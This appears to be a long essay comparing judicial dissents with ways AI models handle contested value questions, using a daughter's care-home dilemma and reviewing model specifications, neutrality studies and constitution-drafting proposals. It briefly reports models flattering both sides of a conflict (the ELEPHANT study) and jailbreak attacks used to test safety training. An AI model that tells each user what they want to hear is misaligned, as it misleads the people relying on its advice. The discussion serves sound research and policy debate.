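Separate opinions do the most practical damage when they divide the majority. Five US justices may agree on who should win a case but not on why, which leaves no majority opinion to follow. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court told lower courts that in such cases they should treat as binding the position of the justices who supported the result "on the narrowest grounds".

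This instruction is hard to follow when neither set of reasons is clearly narrower. In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), the justices had to decide which wetlands the federal Clean Water Act protects. Four, led by Antonin Scalia, would have limited protection to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to relatively permanent bodies of water. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that the case should go back to the lower courts but thought the Act covered any wetland with a "significant nexus" to navigable waters. The other four dissented and would have accepted the government's broader reading.

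Each test could cover wetlands that the other left out. Some appeals courts applied only Kennedy's test, while others let the government win under either, so a landowner's duties could depend on where the land was. The uncertainty lasted until *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), when five justices adopted essentially Scalia's test.

The dissents did not cause this trouble, since lower courts would have had a clear rule if Kennedy had joined Scalia's opinion, even with four dissenters. The case is therefore more a warning about the main answer than about minority views. Suppose an assistant advises the daughter to keep her mother at home and gives five reasons without saying which was decisive. The daughter can't tell whether the advice still holds after her mother's first fall.

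### Two disputes of 2026

Two current disputes concern institutions that already allow separate opinions. In both, critics want to limit those opinions to where they do some good.

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, part of the Organization of American States, examines individual complaints and publishes reports on countries and themes. Its members have long been free to publish separate votes on complaints. In August 2022 the commission adopted Resolution 2/22, which let them do the same for country, thematic and annual reports. By February 2026 it had published separate votes with four thematic reports and four country reports.

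The Due Process of Law Foundation's *Reasoned votes of the members of the IACHR* urges the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to return to its earlier practice of keeping separate opinions out of its general reports. The foundation, which promotes the rule of law in Latin America, notes that the governing treaty mentions separate opinions only for complaints. United Nations human rights committees and the African Commission also leave them out of their general reports. The foundation adds that country reports work through dialogue with governments, and that a published dissent could weaken their recommendations. Its main example is a June 2024 report on El Salvador's state of emergency. Commissioner Carlos Bernal Pulido, joined by a colleague, criticised the report's methods, the rigour of its sources and its choice of testimony. The foundation thinks members should settle such questions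 internally.

Bernal Pulido had made the opposing case in 2022. He welcomed the resolution but dissented from a clause that lets the majority change how, when and where a member's vote appears. He argued that commissioners have a right to free expression and that any restriction on it must meet a very demanding standard. Cerqueira, in *The Inter-American Commission and the praise of dissent*, takes the foundation's side but grants that separate votes have the usual benefits of dissents. He replies to Bernal Pulido that people in judicial or similar office accept limits on what they say in public. He suggests that commissioners should accept that their separate votes may sometimes stay in confidential minutes, at least for a time.

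The foundation's warning about harm is largely a prediction, since the foundation does not show that any government rejected a report because of a dissent. If the criticisms of the El Salvador report were sound, readers needed to see them. The foundation's proposal for future reports is more persuasive. When members reasonably disagree, the report itself should identify where they differ and give reasons for its position, without reproducing the whole debate. An assistant could do the same within a single answer.

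The American dispute is about judges on the federal courts of appeals who write alone. For *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals*, Larsen and Devins (2026) interviewed more than 25 of these judges. They valued separate opinions addressed to colleagues and the parties, but disliked those written to get attention from a national audience, or from "groupies", as one judge put it.

Appeals also tend to take longer when judges write separate opinions. Between 2008 and 2023, the median appeal took 95 days to decide when nobody wrote separately and 154 days when a judge dissented. Writing and answering the dissent probably explains only part of the gap, since judges dissent more often in hard cases, which take longer anyway.

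Larsen and Devins want judges to stop publishing dissents from a court's refusal to rehear a case. The losing side in an appeal can ask the full court to rehear a case that three of its judges have decided. When the court refuses, some judges publish a dissent, even though the case is over in that court. From 2014 to 2024, judges who had not heard the original appeal wrote 84% of these dissents. Republican appointees made up 51% of active judges but wrote 67% of the dissents, whereas an earlier study covering 1943 to 2012 had found no real gap between the two parties' appointees.

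Defenders say these dissents alert the Supreme Court to important cases. When a losing party sought review after one, the Court agreed to hear the case 37% of the time, compared with 3.8% for all paid petitions. But important cases may attract both the dissent and the Court's interest, and Larsen and Devins think specialist lawyers would find those cases without the dissents. Judge Chad Readler defends the practice more broadly, arguing that open debate about weighty issues increases a court's legitimacy.

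Larsen and Devins accept ordinary dissents, written by judges who heard the case, as a possible sign of careful deliberation. Several judges told them that dissenters sometimes withdraw an opinion in exchange for a change to the majority opinion. Their distinction between audiences is useful for assistants too. The daughter may be able to use the argument for moving her mother now, but a sentence that a developer includes mainly so that critics will call the assistant balanced doesn't help her.

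### Why an assistant might give only its answer

People usually ask for advice because they have to do something. The daughter has to tell the care home whether she wants the room. She has argued the question with her brother and knows the arguments on each side, so she needs a judgement from outside the family. If the assistant gives one and then argues against it, she may be no closer to a decision.

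Mentioning a view also gives it standing. An assistant leaves out nearly everything people have thought about the care of old people, so a user can reasonably assume that whatever it includes deserves attention. Adding a count of supporters may not correct this impression. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts took each side on a range of questions. Participants who also read a comment from an expert on each side distinguished less sharply between questions on which the experts largely agreed and questions on which they were divided than participants who saw only the numbers. Koehler was studying the effects of news coverage, but an answer with a paragraph for each side has much the same form.

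This kind of false balance does the most harm where the evidence or the moral agreement is strong. Suppose the daughter asks whether a supplement she has seen advertised will reverse her mother's dementia. No supplement does, and mentioning people who report improvement could lead her to put off a decision she needs to make. Or suppose she asks whether she may hide sleeping tablets in her mother's tea, without telling a doctor, to keep her in bed at night. A model could easily argue that everyone would sleep better, but including that argument would make a dangerous deception look like a respectable option.

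In *ELEPHANT*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) described personal conflicts to language models from each party's side in separate prompts. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. This is probably because models tend to agree with whoever is asking, but the effect resembles false balance, which neither user can see because each sees only one conversation. By contrast, in the clinical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues tested, the models nearly always recommended one option even where physicians were divided. Training models to give one consistent verdict would help reduce the false balance but could make them even less likely to disclose real disagreement among experts.

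### The value choice inside a single answer

Opponents reply that a single answer to a contested value question hides a choice. The lone reply that advised keeping the mother at home reads like a practical assessment, but it works only if an informed wish outweighs the risk that remains. An assistant with the opposite priority could write something just as fluent from the same facts:

> I would take the room. She has left the gas on twice, her dementia will get worse, and a good place may not be available when you need one.

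The daughter knows both sides from arguing with her brother, but that does not fully protect her. She may not realise that the assistant's answer depends on the same point they disagree about. She could take it for an outsider's finding that one of them is right, and tell her brother so. As with a hidden choice of meaning, the assistant may also apply the same priority when it answers thousands of other families.

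A defender of the single answer can meet much of this objection by stating the priority openly, as the Due Process of Law Foundation recommends for the commission's reports:

> I would keep her at home for now, with an electric cooker and a daily carer. That puts her clear wish ahead of a moderate gain in safety, which I think is right while she still understands the risk.

In this reply, the AI commits to a view and admits that the view depends on a value judgement, without presenting the other side. The daughter can see where to disagree, but she doesn't learn the best reasons for disagreeing, such as the possibility that her mother would settle in more easily now than in a year. She may not need to be told this after weeks of argument with her brother, though an only child asking for the first time might never think of it.

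## The case for setting out the views and giving no verdict

An assistant that openly ranks the mother's wish above her safety has still sided with the brother against the daughter. Supporters of a third approach think it should take neither side. On contested value questions, they want an assistant to describe the reasonable views, give the best reasons for each and keep any opinion to itself. They point out that one system advises a great many people, that users are entitled to reach their own conclusions, and that nobody has authorised a company to settle public disputes.

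### One adviser for very many people

Suppose 100,000 families face the daughter's choice in one year, and experienced social workers would split 60 to 40 in favour of care at home. If each family consulted a different social worker, about 40,000 would be advised to move the parent. If they all consulted one assistant that always ranked care at home first, none would. These figures are illustrative, but Chandak and colleagues found a similar gap between models and physicians.

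Uniform advice also makes mistakes harder to notice. Social workers err in different directions, so families who compare the advice they received may notice the differences. An assistant that gives too much weight to independence does so with every family, and friends asked for a second opinion may have heard the same thing from the same system.

This argument is stronger against uniform advice than for withholding advice. A developer could restore the variety by having the assistant recommend care at home to 60% of families and a move to the other 40%, though few people would want advice chosen at random. Alternatively, the assistant could give one answer and a minority view, which would let every family hear the case for moving. Withholding a verdict would not end the uniformity either, because every family would receive much the same list of views.

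### Whose decision it is

A supreme court also decides questions for millions of people at once. But a constitution gives it that task, elected politicians usually help choose its judges, and a legislature can often change the law in response to a ruling. None of this applies to an AI company. While a parliament debates assisted dying, the developer of a popular assistant has no more right to settle the question than any other business, and it has a much larger audience.

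OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raises a related worry in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If it trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company doesn't expect smarter models to solve this problem, because a model needs more than intelligence to know how to trade one value against another.

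However, newspapers publish editorials without anyone's authorisation, and an opinion settles nothing unless people follow it. So the argument about authority depends partly on how much users defer to an assistant, which experiments could measure. The argument also has little bearing on the daughter's problem, because no parliament will decide whether her mother should move, and the daughter herself asked for an opinion.

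The argument from users' freedom has a similar limit. A friend who tells the daughter "I would take the room" leaves the decision to her, and she may think more clearly with a definite opinion to argue against. Hidden influence is more concerning, because she can't resist what she doesn't notice. That counts against an assistant that leaves out inconvenient facts, but much less against one that openly gives its recommendation and reasons. The mother's freedom matters too, and respecting the daughter's conclusion doesn't protect it.

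### What the companies ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document describing how its models should behave, treats forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy and bars the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". It should present the strongest arguments for each significant view and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant may therefore stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong.

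The same version limits this neutrality. The assistant should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and it should answer plainly when there is no valid opposing view, such as by saying yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. If a user insists on it picking a side in a debate, the assistant in OpenAI's sample reply flips an imaginary coin. This keeps it neutral but doesn't help anyone who wanted a considered opinion.

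Neutrality is also only a default. If a user asks for a one-sided argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the assistant should write it. A company that builds a product on the model can instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the product's users may not know this. OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, which users normally don't see, in its own products, including ChatGPT.

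OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It organises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Objectivity remains a strong default, according to a Taiwanese news report, 林's *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they would like to hear.

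The ban on guessing matters more because the new version also instructs models to use memories and past conversations to understand what people want. Without the ban, an assistant that remembered users' politics could give conservatives and progressives different accounts of the same dispute, and neither group would know. 林 also reports OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully follow the published text.

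In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the two versions "philosophically and practically similar". He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. The care-home question is one such case, because it is partly a moral question and partly a request for practical help.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026. According to its announcement, the constitution covers Claude's ethics in general, and the company may add guidelines on specific matters such as medical advice. Claude should usually put those guidelines ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, but they must never conflict with the constitution as a whole. The daughter's question could fall under both, since it concerns a patient's care and a conflict between values.

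### A neutrality rule for government purchases

In the United States, neutrality is also a condition of selling language models to the federal government. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. That December, the director of the Office of Management and Budget sent agencies a memorandum on how to apply it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out two principles from the order. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas".

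Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. On a plain reading, this restricts hidden verdicts more than open ones. The reply "this puts her wish ahead of her safety" would be easier to defend under the rule than a reply that presented the same ranking as a medical finding.

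The memorandum covers models that agencies buy, except for national security systems, where it only encourages compliance. It does not regulate what companies sell to the public. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles, and they must ask sellers for basic documents about each model. They may also ask for more, including the results and methods of any bias tests. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

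In guidance issued in May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) criticises it in *Lawfare* for letting sellers evaluate their own models and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The order's title illustrates a problem with any such rule. "Woke" is mostly a critics' word for their opponents' views, so the order requires neutrality in one side's language. A government that used a different word could apply the same principle to different answers.

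### Testing whether a model is even-handed

One method Vought mentions uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws, then for one against them, and check whether both are equally thorough and confident. A model that writes three confident pages for one side and a hesitant paragraph for the other is treating the two sides differently.

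The faults that OpenAI's test of political bias checks for include expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional political language and covering contested topics from one side, according to the press report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. The report objects that OpenAI never defines bias. A definition would have to specify when two sides deserve equal treatment, and paired prompts can't determine this. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would look even-handed but would be spreading false balance.

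A model can also write balanced answers and still favour one side when it is given a different task. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with roughly 900 two-option questions from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, political controversies, ambiguous sentences and matters of taste. Where the researchers knew how people had answered, they kept only questions on which no more than 70% had chosen the same option. They gave the questions to five models: Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o.

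| Role | What the model did | What counted as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Answer generator | Agreed, disagreed or called the question debatable | Calling it debatable or accepting both sides |
| Judge of pairs | Compared a short argument for each side | Declaring a tie |
| Judge of single arguments | Scored each argument separately from 0 to 10 | Giving both the same score |
| Debater | Two copies argued over three rounds and a third chose the winner | Declaring a tie |

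The models were generally most neutral when they generated answers, especially to controversial and subjective questions. When they compared two arguments, every model was less neutral on every dataset. They were also less neutral in nearly all the debates about controversial questions and moral dilemmas. How often a given judge declared a tie changed little when different models argued, which suggests that the judge's own tendencies mattered more than the debate. Some verdicts followed a pattern. On moral dilemmas the judges often preferred to save more lives, and on political disputes they relied on constitutional precedent, which tends to favour existing arrangements.

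Scoring arguments one at a time gave more mixed results, partly because judges often gave equal marks to two well-written arguments. This exposes a weakness in the measure: a judge may prefer an argument for its writing without favouring its conclusion, and the study would still count that as a loss of neutrality.

The high scores for answer generators also depended on the prompt, which offered "debatable" as an option. When the researchers asked GPT-4o open questions without that option, it often picked a side. The five models are now old, but the newer ones that Chandak and colleagues tested also picked sides without being told to choose. Developers who want an assistant to withhold its verdict will probably have to train or instruct it to do so.

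Radharapu and colleagues suspect that current training may create only "a facade of neutrality". This matters because developers use models as judges to train other models. A judge that regularly picks one side of a moral dilemma could pass that preference on, even if its own answers to users look balanced. The researchers do not conclude that neutrality is always right. They note that alcohol is legal in some countries and illegal in others, so developers may reasonably want a model to take a definite position in each.

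### Choosing and ordering the views

A list of views is never a complete record of what people think. Someone has to decide which views to include, which comes first and how to describe each one. OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives each side three sentences. The case in favour mentions public services and fairness, since richer people can afford to contribute more. But the case against covers only economic effects, such as lower investment and money moving abroad, and leaves out the moral argument that people are entitled to keep what they have earned. A reader could conclude that only supporters of the tax rise care about justice.

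OpenAI's rule about proportionate attention still requires this kind of judgement. A view can be popular but poorly supported, or the reverse, and the rule does not specify whether popularity or support should count for more. Popularity also varies by place, so an answer about euthanasia that reflected opinion in the Netherlands would look lopsided in Poland.

The exception for human rights requires a judgement too. Many opponents of abortion think it violates a fundamental right to life, and many supporters think a ban violates a woman's fundamental right to control her own body. To treat abortion as an open question, a developer has to decide that neither claim belongs in the same class as the claim that slavery is wrong, a decision that may be sensible but isn't neutral between the two sides.

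Supporters can reply that a badly chosen list of views does less damage than a wrong verdict, because users can still compare the views it includes. That is often true, but users who are new to a question are unlikely to notice what the list leaves out.

### When nobody decides

Court practice offers little support for giving no verdict, because judges usually have to decide their cases rather than just survey the arguments. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to rule on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient may be prosecuted for denying justice.

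Judges sometimes hold that a question is not theirs to answer, but this also has consequences. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), challengers argued that politicians in North Carolina and Maryland had drawn electoral districts to favour their own parties. The US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that federal courts could not decide such claims. The Court did not approve of the maps, but its ruling ended the federal challenges to them, which was what the maps' defenders wanted.

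OpenAI accepts a version of this point in its 2025 guidance, which says that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", so the assistant should not avoid a subject just because it is controversial. An assistant that explains both sides of a tax dispute is discussing it, and may even unsettle people who had never questioned the current rate. But when a decision has a deadline, a balanced discussion can still favour whatever happens if nobody acts.

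The daughter is in this position. While she considers the reasonable views, her mother stays at home with the gas cooker, and another family may take the room. Her brother gets the result he prefers without persuading her. An assistant that withholds a verdict can reduce this effect by telling her what will happen if she does nothing. It can also give firm advice on points nobody disputes, such as replacing the cooker.

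### Public controversies and private choices

The arguments for withholding a verdict are strongest when the answer would govern other people. If someone asks whether the state should pay for care at home, an assistant's opinion could influence many voters on a matter that a legislature has to settle. When the daughter asks about her own mother, the main objection to withholding a verdict is that she may not get the help she came for.

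In its 2025 examples, OpenAI extends this reticence to some private choices. When a user who is unsure of her feelings asks whether to break up with a man, in the approved reply the assistant tells her that only she can decide and asks when things started to change. OpenAI rejects a reply that simply tells her to leave him, which seems right because one sentence about fading feelings is not enough to judge a relationship. The daughter has provided much more, including her mother's diagnosis, her stated wish and the two incidents with the gas.

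Another example concerns whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved reply gives no overall winner, but it does connect each choice to a reason a person might have, such as wanting to give a dog a home or needing a breed that suits an allergy. An assistant could treat the daughter's question in the same way:

> Whatever you decide, I'd replace the gas cooker this week. If her wish to stay matters most to you, I'd arrange a daily carer and let the room go. If you could not live with an accident that a move would have prevented, I'd take the room. I'd also ask the care home today how long it will hold the room, because you may lose it while you are deciding.

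This gives her specific advice without ranking her values for her. It works well if she knows what matters most to her but not what follows from it. It works less well if she can't settle the ranking. The assistant might then ask what she would regret more, or offer an opinion if she still wants one.

Some personal decisions, such as whether to have an abortion, are also matters of public dispute. An assistant can explain a pregnant woman's medical and legal options and help her think through her own convictions, but recommending a choice would also mean taking a position in that dispute. Voting raises the concern about scale more directly. A vote is a personal choice meant to settle public questions, and an assistant that recommended the same candidate to everyone who asked could affect the result.

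## The case for recording disagreement in the rules that train the model

An assistant's developer writes rules that partly determine whether it gives advice, adds a minority view or stays neutral. Supporters of a fourth position want to record disagreement in those rules first. A few people write a model's constitution, which the model then applies in millions of private conversations. If those people disagreed about a rule, supporters think the constitution should include both the winning and losing versions, with reasons for each. Individual answers would mention the disagreement only sometimes.

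These documents influence how models behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes" Claude's behavior. The daughter's exchange stays private, but the people who write the next version of the rules can read a published minority text.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue in *Living constitutions* that countries that build their own language models should write constitutions with their citizens and keep revising them. They set out a detailed procedure, using Denmark as their example. Values change over time, but citizens also disagree at any given moment. They argue that a text that resolves every disagreement has selected some people's views and "called the selection consensus".

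### Settled, contested and underdetermined

Under this procedure, each provision of the constitution has one of three statuses. A provision is settled if deliberation ends without a material objection. Most provisions should be settled, and those grounded in human rights are settled from the start.

A provision counts as contested if people still disagree about it in good faith after deliberating. The constitution then gives a primary formulation and at least one minority formulation, and records who proposed each, why, and at what stage.

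A provision is underdetermined if the constitution's drafters deliberately leave the matter open until someone deploys the model. Beltoft and colleagues give the example of a model that works across countries with conflicting laws. The drafters can require the model to obey whichever law applies, but they cannot know in advance which law that will be.

Any participant may ask for contested status, but they must show three things. The disagreement must survive informed deliberation. It must belong to a constituency, meaning a recognisable group of people, not just to individuals. And it must concern values rather than facts.

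Two of these requirements closely match the idea of reasonable disagreement about values. The constituency requirement is narrower. A judge can dissent alone, but a single citizen could not get a provision marked as contested, however good their argument. The rule keeps out eccentric objections, but it could also exclude a thoughtful minority scattered across every age, class and region. The difficulties Rawls described can divide people from the same background, as they divide the daughter and her brother.

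The procedure also departs from court practice by having the same body draft both the primary text and the minority text. Beltoft and colleagues fear that a separate body would write the minority text less well, which they call "a quiet way of losing an argument". But drafters who rejected a view may describe it in a way that is easy to reject, as Flanders warned about judges who summarise the losing side's case. Letting the constituency approve the wording would reduce that risk.

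### Why keep the text that lost

Beltoft and colleagues give three reasons for keeping minority texts: one epistemic, one about legitimacy and one about accountability. The epistemic reason is that a recorded dissent makes revision easier, because the next drafters have an alternative already written, and shows how the document developed.

One reason to record disagreement is legitimacy. Admitting a disagreement is more honest than implying an agreement that doesn't exist, and it keeps the losing group involved. The argument follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. A rule that one group still rejects after deliberation seems to fail that standard. A label recording the disagreement may help, because people can agree that the document describes their dispute fairly even if they can't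 agree on the rule.

Recording disagreement makes the process more accountable, because outsiders can't check whether one group has captured it if the constitution contains only the winning texts. If the same constituency is in the minority in version after version, that may be a sign that something is wrong. It isn't proof, since a small group with unusual views could lose every time in a fair process.

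They cite the separate and dissenting opinions of constitutional courts as a precedent, because such opinions preserve alternatives that later majorities sometimes adopt. They give no figures for how often that happens.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points to another use for such a record, in interpreting unclear rules. Legislatures produce documents that help courts work out what an unclear statute means, although lawyers argue about how to use them. The usual process for writing AI constitutions leaves no comparable history. A minority text and the reasons for it would supply part of that history, because an interpreter could see which reading the drafters considered but did not adopt.

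### A contested provision for the care-home question

For a first Danish draft, Beltoft and colleagues suggest starting from existing laws, professional ethics and surveys of national values. They do not draft a contested provision. One for the daughter's question might read as follows, with invented constituencies:

An example is a rule on where a person with early dementia should live, marked as contested and due for review in two years. It applies when a relative asks for advice and the person with dementia still understands the choice and its risks. The primary text, proposed by organisations of older people during the first consultation, gives the person's settled wish priority over a moderate gain in safety, because an adult who understands a risk is entitled to take it. Under this text, the model should recommend the home the person wants, with steps to reduce the danger. The minority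 text, proposed by organisations of family carers in the same consultation, gives equal weight to the person's wish, the person's safety and the burden on relatives, because a wish to stay at home does not oblige anyone else to provide the care. Under this text, the model should recommend a move the person does not want if staying would demand too much of a relative. The model should follow the primary text by default and say that it is contested. It should explain the minority text if the user asks or describes serious strain.

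The provision covers only the dispute about values, so it leaves out the claim that people with dementia settle more easily into a care home if they move early.

The last line goes beyond what Beltoft and colleagues propose. They want the constitution to mark a disagreement but let the people who train and deploy the model choose among three options for how it behaves.

The model could show the range of reasonable positions. Fu and colleagues trained small models to offer several perspectives without being prompted to, which suggests that developers can train this behaviour.

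Alternatively, the model could follow the primary text by default, with the minority text as a legitimate setting for particular services. A carers' charity might use the minority text for its advice line. The charity should tell callers this, because otherwise the daughter could get opposite advice from two services built on the same model and not know why.

Or the model could abstain and defer to a person, which Beltoft and colleagues think is often right for high-stakes decisions in public services. If a local council used the model to help allocate care-home places, a social worker should make the decision. Deferring makes less sense when the daughter asks for advice, because the decision is already hers.

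### A simulated committee

Letting the public propose rules also lets malicious people try to sabotage them. Beltoft and colleagues tested their process with an agent-based model, a simulation in which artificial actors behave according to fixed probabilities. The simulation has 1,000 citizens, some honest and some malicious, and a committee of 50. Developers hold 25 seats, and the researchers assume they are all honest. Citizens drawn at random fill the other 25.

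Each run has 100 rounds. In each round, citizens propose 20 provisions, and 5% of citizens review existing provisions and may claim that one is contested. The committee can handle 20 items per round. A run succeeds if at least 90% of the settled and contested provisions are harmless at the end.

The main result is that the process withstands 50% malicious citizens if 75% of the committee means well. The second figure follows from the first: if half the citizens are malicious, so are about half of the 25 citizen members, which leaves about 37.5 honest members out of 50. An honest member mistakenly votes for a harmful provision 15% of the time, and a malicious member votes for it 95% of the time. On average, a harmful provision therefore gets

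37.5 × 0.15 + 12.5 × 0.95 = 17.5 votes.

A harmful provision needs 25 votes to pass, so the committee rejects nearly all of them. If citizens held all 50 seats, the same calculation would give 27.5 votes, and most harmful provisions would pass. The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers are honest.

The researchers ran each setting 30 times and looked for the largest share of malicious citizens at which at least 95% of runs succeeded. That share was 55% when malicious citizens proposed harmful provisions, 80% when they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and 65% with a mixture of the two.

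Flooding did more harm to the record of dissent than harmful proposals did. Averaged over all shares of malicious citizens, the committee granted 46% of genuine claims of disagreement under flooding and 83% under harmful proposals. Most of the difference came from genuine claims waiting in the queue. Even with no malicious citizens, the committee granted only 82% and ended with an average backlog of 465 items. A real committee would need enough time to hear objections, or it would lose some of the dissents it was supposed to preserve.

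The simulation contains no constituencies and no minority texts. Each provision either has genuine disagreement or lacks it, and the researchers assumed that honest members judge this correctly 90% of the time. Malicious citizens never coordinate. The researchers also did not train a model on a constitution with contested provisions, so their results apply to the committee and not to how an assistant would behave.

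### Principles, cases and reasons

Even a constitution written fairly may be too vague to guide a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) compares AI models to judges because both have to apply general language to situations nobody foresaw. A developer who tells a model to be "just" leaves it to fill in the meaning from its training data. Courts make such words more definite by deciding cases and giving reasons, and Caputo wants developers to do the same.

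Caputo suggests asking members of the public to choose principles, then having a language model generate cases that test them. People would decide the cases and explain their decisions, and developers would use the results in training. Where people who chose different principles decide a case the same way, the model can learn that decision without anyone settling the dispute over principles. Caputo takes this idea from Sunstein's work on incompletely theorised agreements.

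For the care-home provision, people could consider a series of similar families. In one, the mother understands the risk and her daughter lives next door. In another, she no longer understands that gas can explode. Supporters of the primary and minority texts might agree about both families and disagree only about some cases in between. The drafters could then mark only those cases as contested, whereas the dispute might have seemed much wider if people had considered only a general rule.

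Caputo also worries that a model's rules may leave out minority views. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a constitution. The participants formed two groups that disagreed about, for example, whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. The resulting text followed the majority and omitted the other group's views. Caputo proposes "meta-principles", higher-ranking rules that tell a model how to balance other principles and when to protect minority views. Beltoft and colleagues would keep the minority's own text alongside the majority's. The two proposals complement each other, because a model that has both texts still needs a meta-principle for using them.

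The approach to case-based training that Caputo discusses had not yet produced a trained model when he wrote. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, have since tested a related method. They trained two small open models to reason about dangerous requests, using either detailed safety rules or brief rules with example cases. Under one automated attack designed to trick the models into helping, LLaMA-3-8B scored 27.5 for harmfulness after training with cases and 33.9 after training with detailed rules. For the other model, the scores were 66.0 and 67.5. Training with cases also did less damage to the models' helpfulness on safe requests. These results favour cases, but the requests had fairly clear right answers, so the tests don't show how a model would learn from cases on which people disagree.

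Some evidence also suggests that the reasons behind a rule affect what a model learns. In an experiment by Anthropic, two models learned to prefer the same cheeses from identical training examples. Before that, one had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Each model then applied the value from its documents to new situations. A provision's stated grounds could therefore influence how a model handles families the drafters never considered.

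The effect may not last. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the researchers had not tested the method against stronger training pressure, such as reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes related experiments on a model about the size of o4-mini, using a different set of documents about AI behaviour. Further reinforcement learning outweighed the documents' effect in situations unlike those in training. A developer would have to check at the end of training that the model still treated a minority text as intended.

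### Whether opposed rules train inconsistent behaviour

A model trained on two opposed rules might tell one family to follow the mother's wish and tell another family in almost the same situation to override it. Research on existing rules gives some grounds for this worry.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from four companies gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests.

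The researchers also had three AI judges decide, by majority vote, whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's Model Spec. All five failed in 9.7% of the cases where they differed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they differed least. Some of these failures involved principles that contradict each other. The comparison doesn't prove that contradictions caused the failures, because hard requests may produce both disagreement and mistakes. But Anthropic's account of the study offers a plausible explanation, which is that the training signal becomes mixed when a specification gives no clear guidance on a conflict.

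Vague wording can cause trouble even without a contradiction. He and colleagues asked five models to judge whether responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then told the models how to interpret the five most divisive rules, for example narrowly or broadly. This generally made the models' judgments more consistent, though how much it helped depended on the rule and the instruction.

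So the question is whether a contested provision comes with clear instructions. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, provide a useful definition. Two rules are inconsistent if

- they have the same authority,
- both apply in some possible situation, and
- no response can satisfy both, even after taking the surrounding text into account.

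The researchers extracted 405 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and confirmed five inconsistencies. In one, a rule against changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask the model to change conflicts with a rule that code should normally run without syntax errors. If a user asks the model to add comments to faulty code and return only the code, it can't follow both rules.

The care-home provision could fail the same test without its last line. Beltoft and colleagues give minority texts the same standing as primary texts, whereas a court's dissent has no legal force. Both texts would apply to the daughter, and if the strain on her were severe, they would require opposite recommendations. The last line removes the contradiction by specifying which text the model should follow and when it should mention the other. Beltoft and colleagues have good reason to leave such instructions out of the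 constitution, since different services may need different behaviour, but someone has to add them before training starts.

With that addition, a contested provision could also meet the usual drafting standard of coherence. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) judges AI constitutions partly by whether their principles can coexist without contradiction. A document can state both that people disagree and what the model should do about it without contradicting itself.

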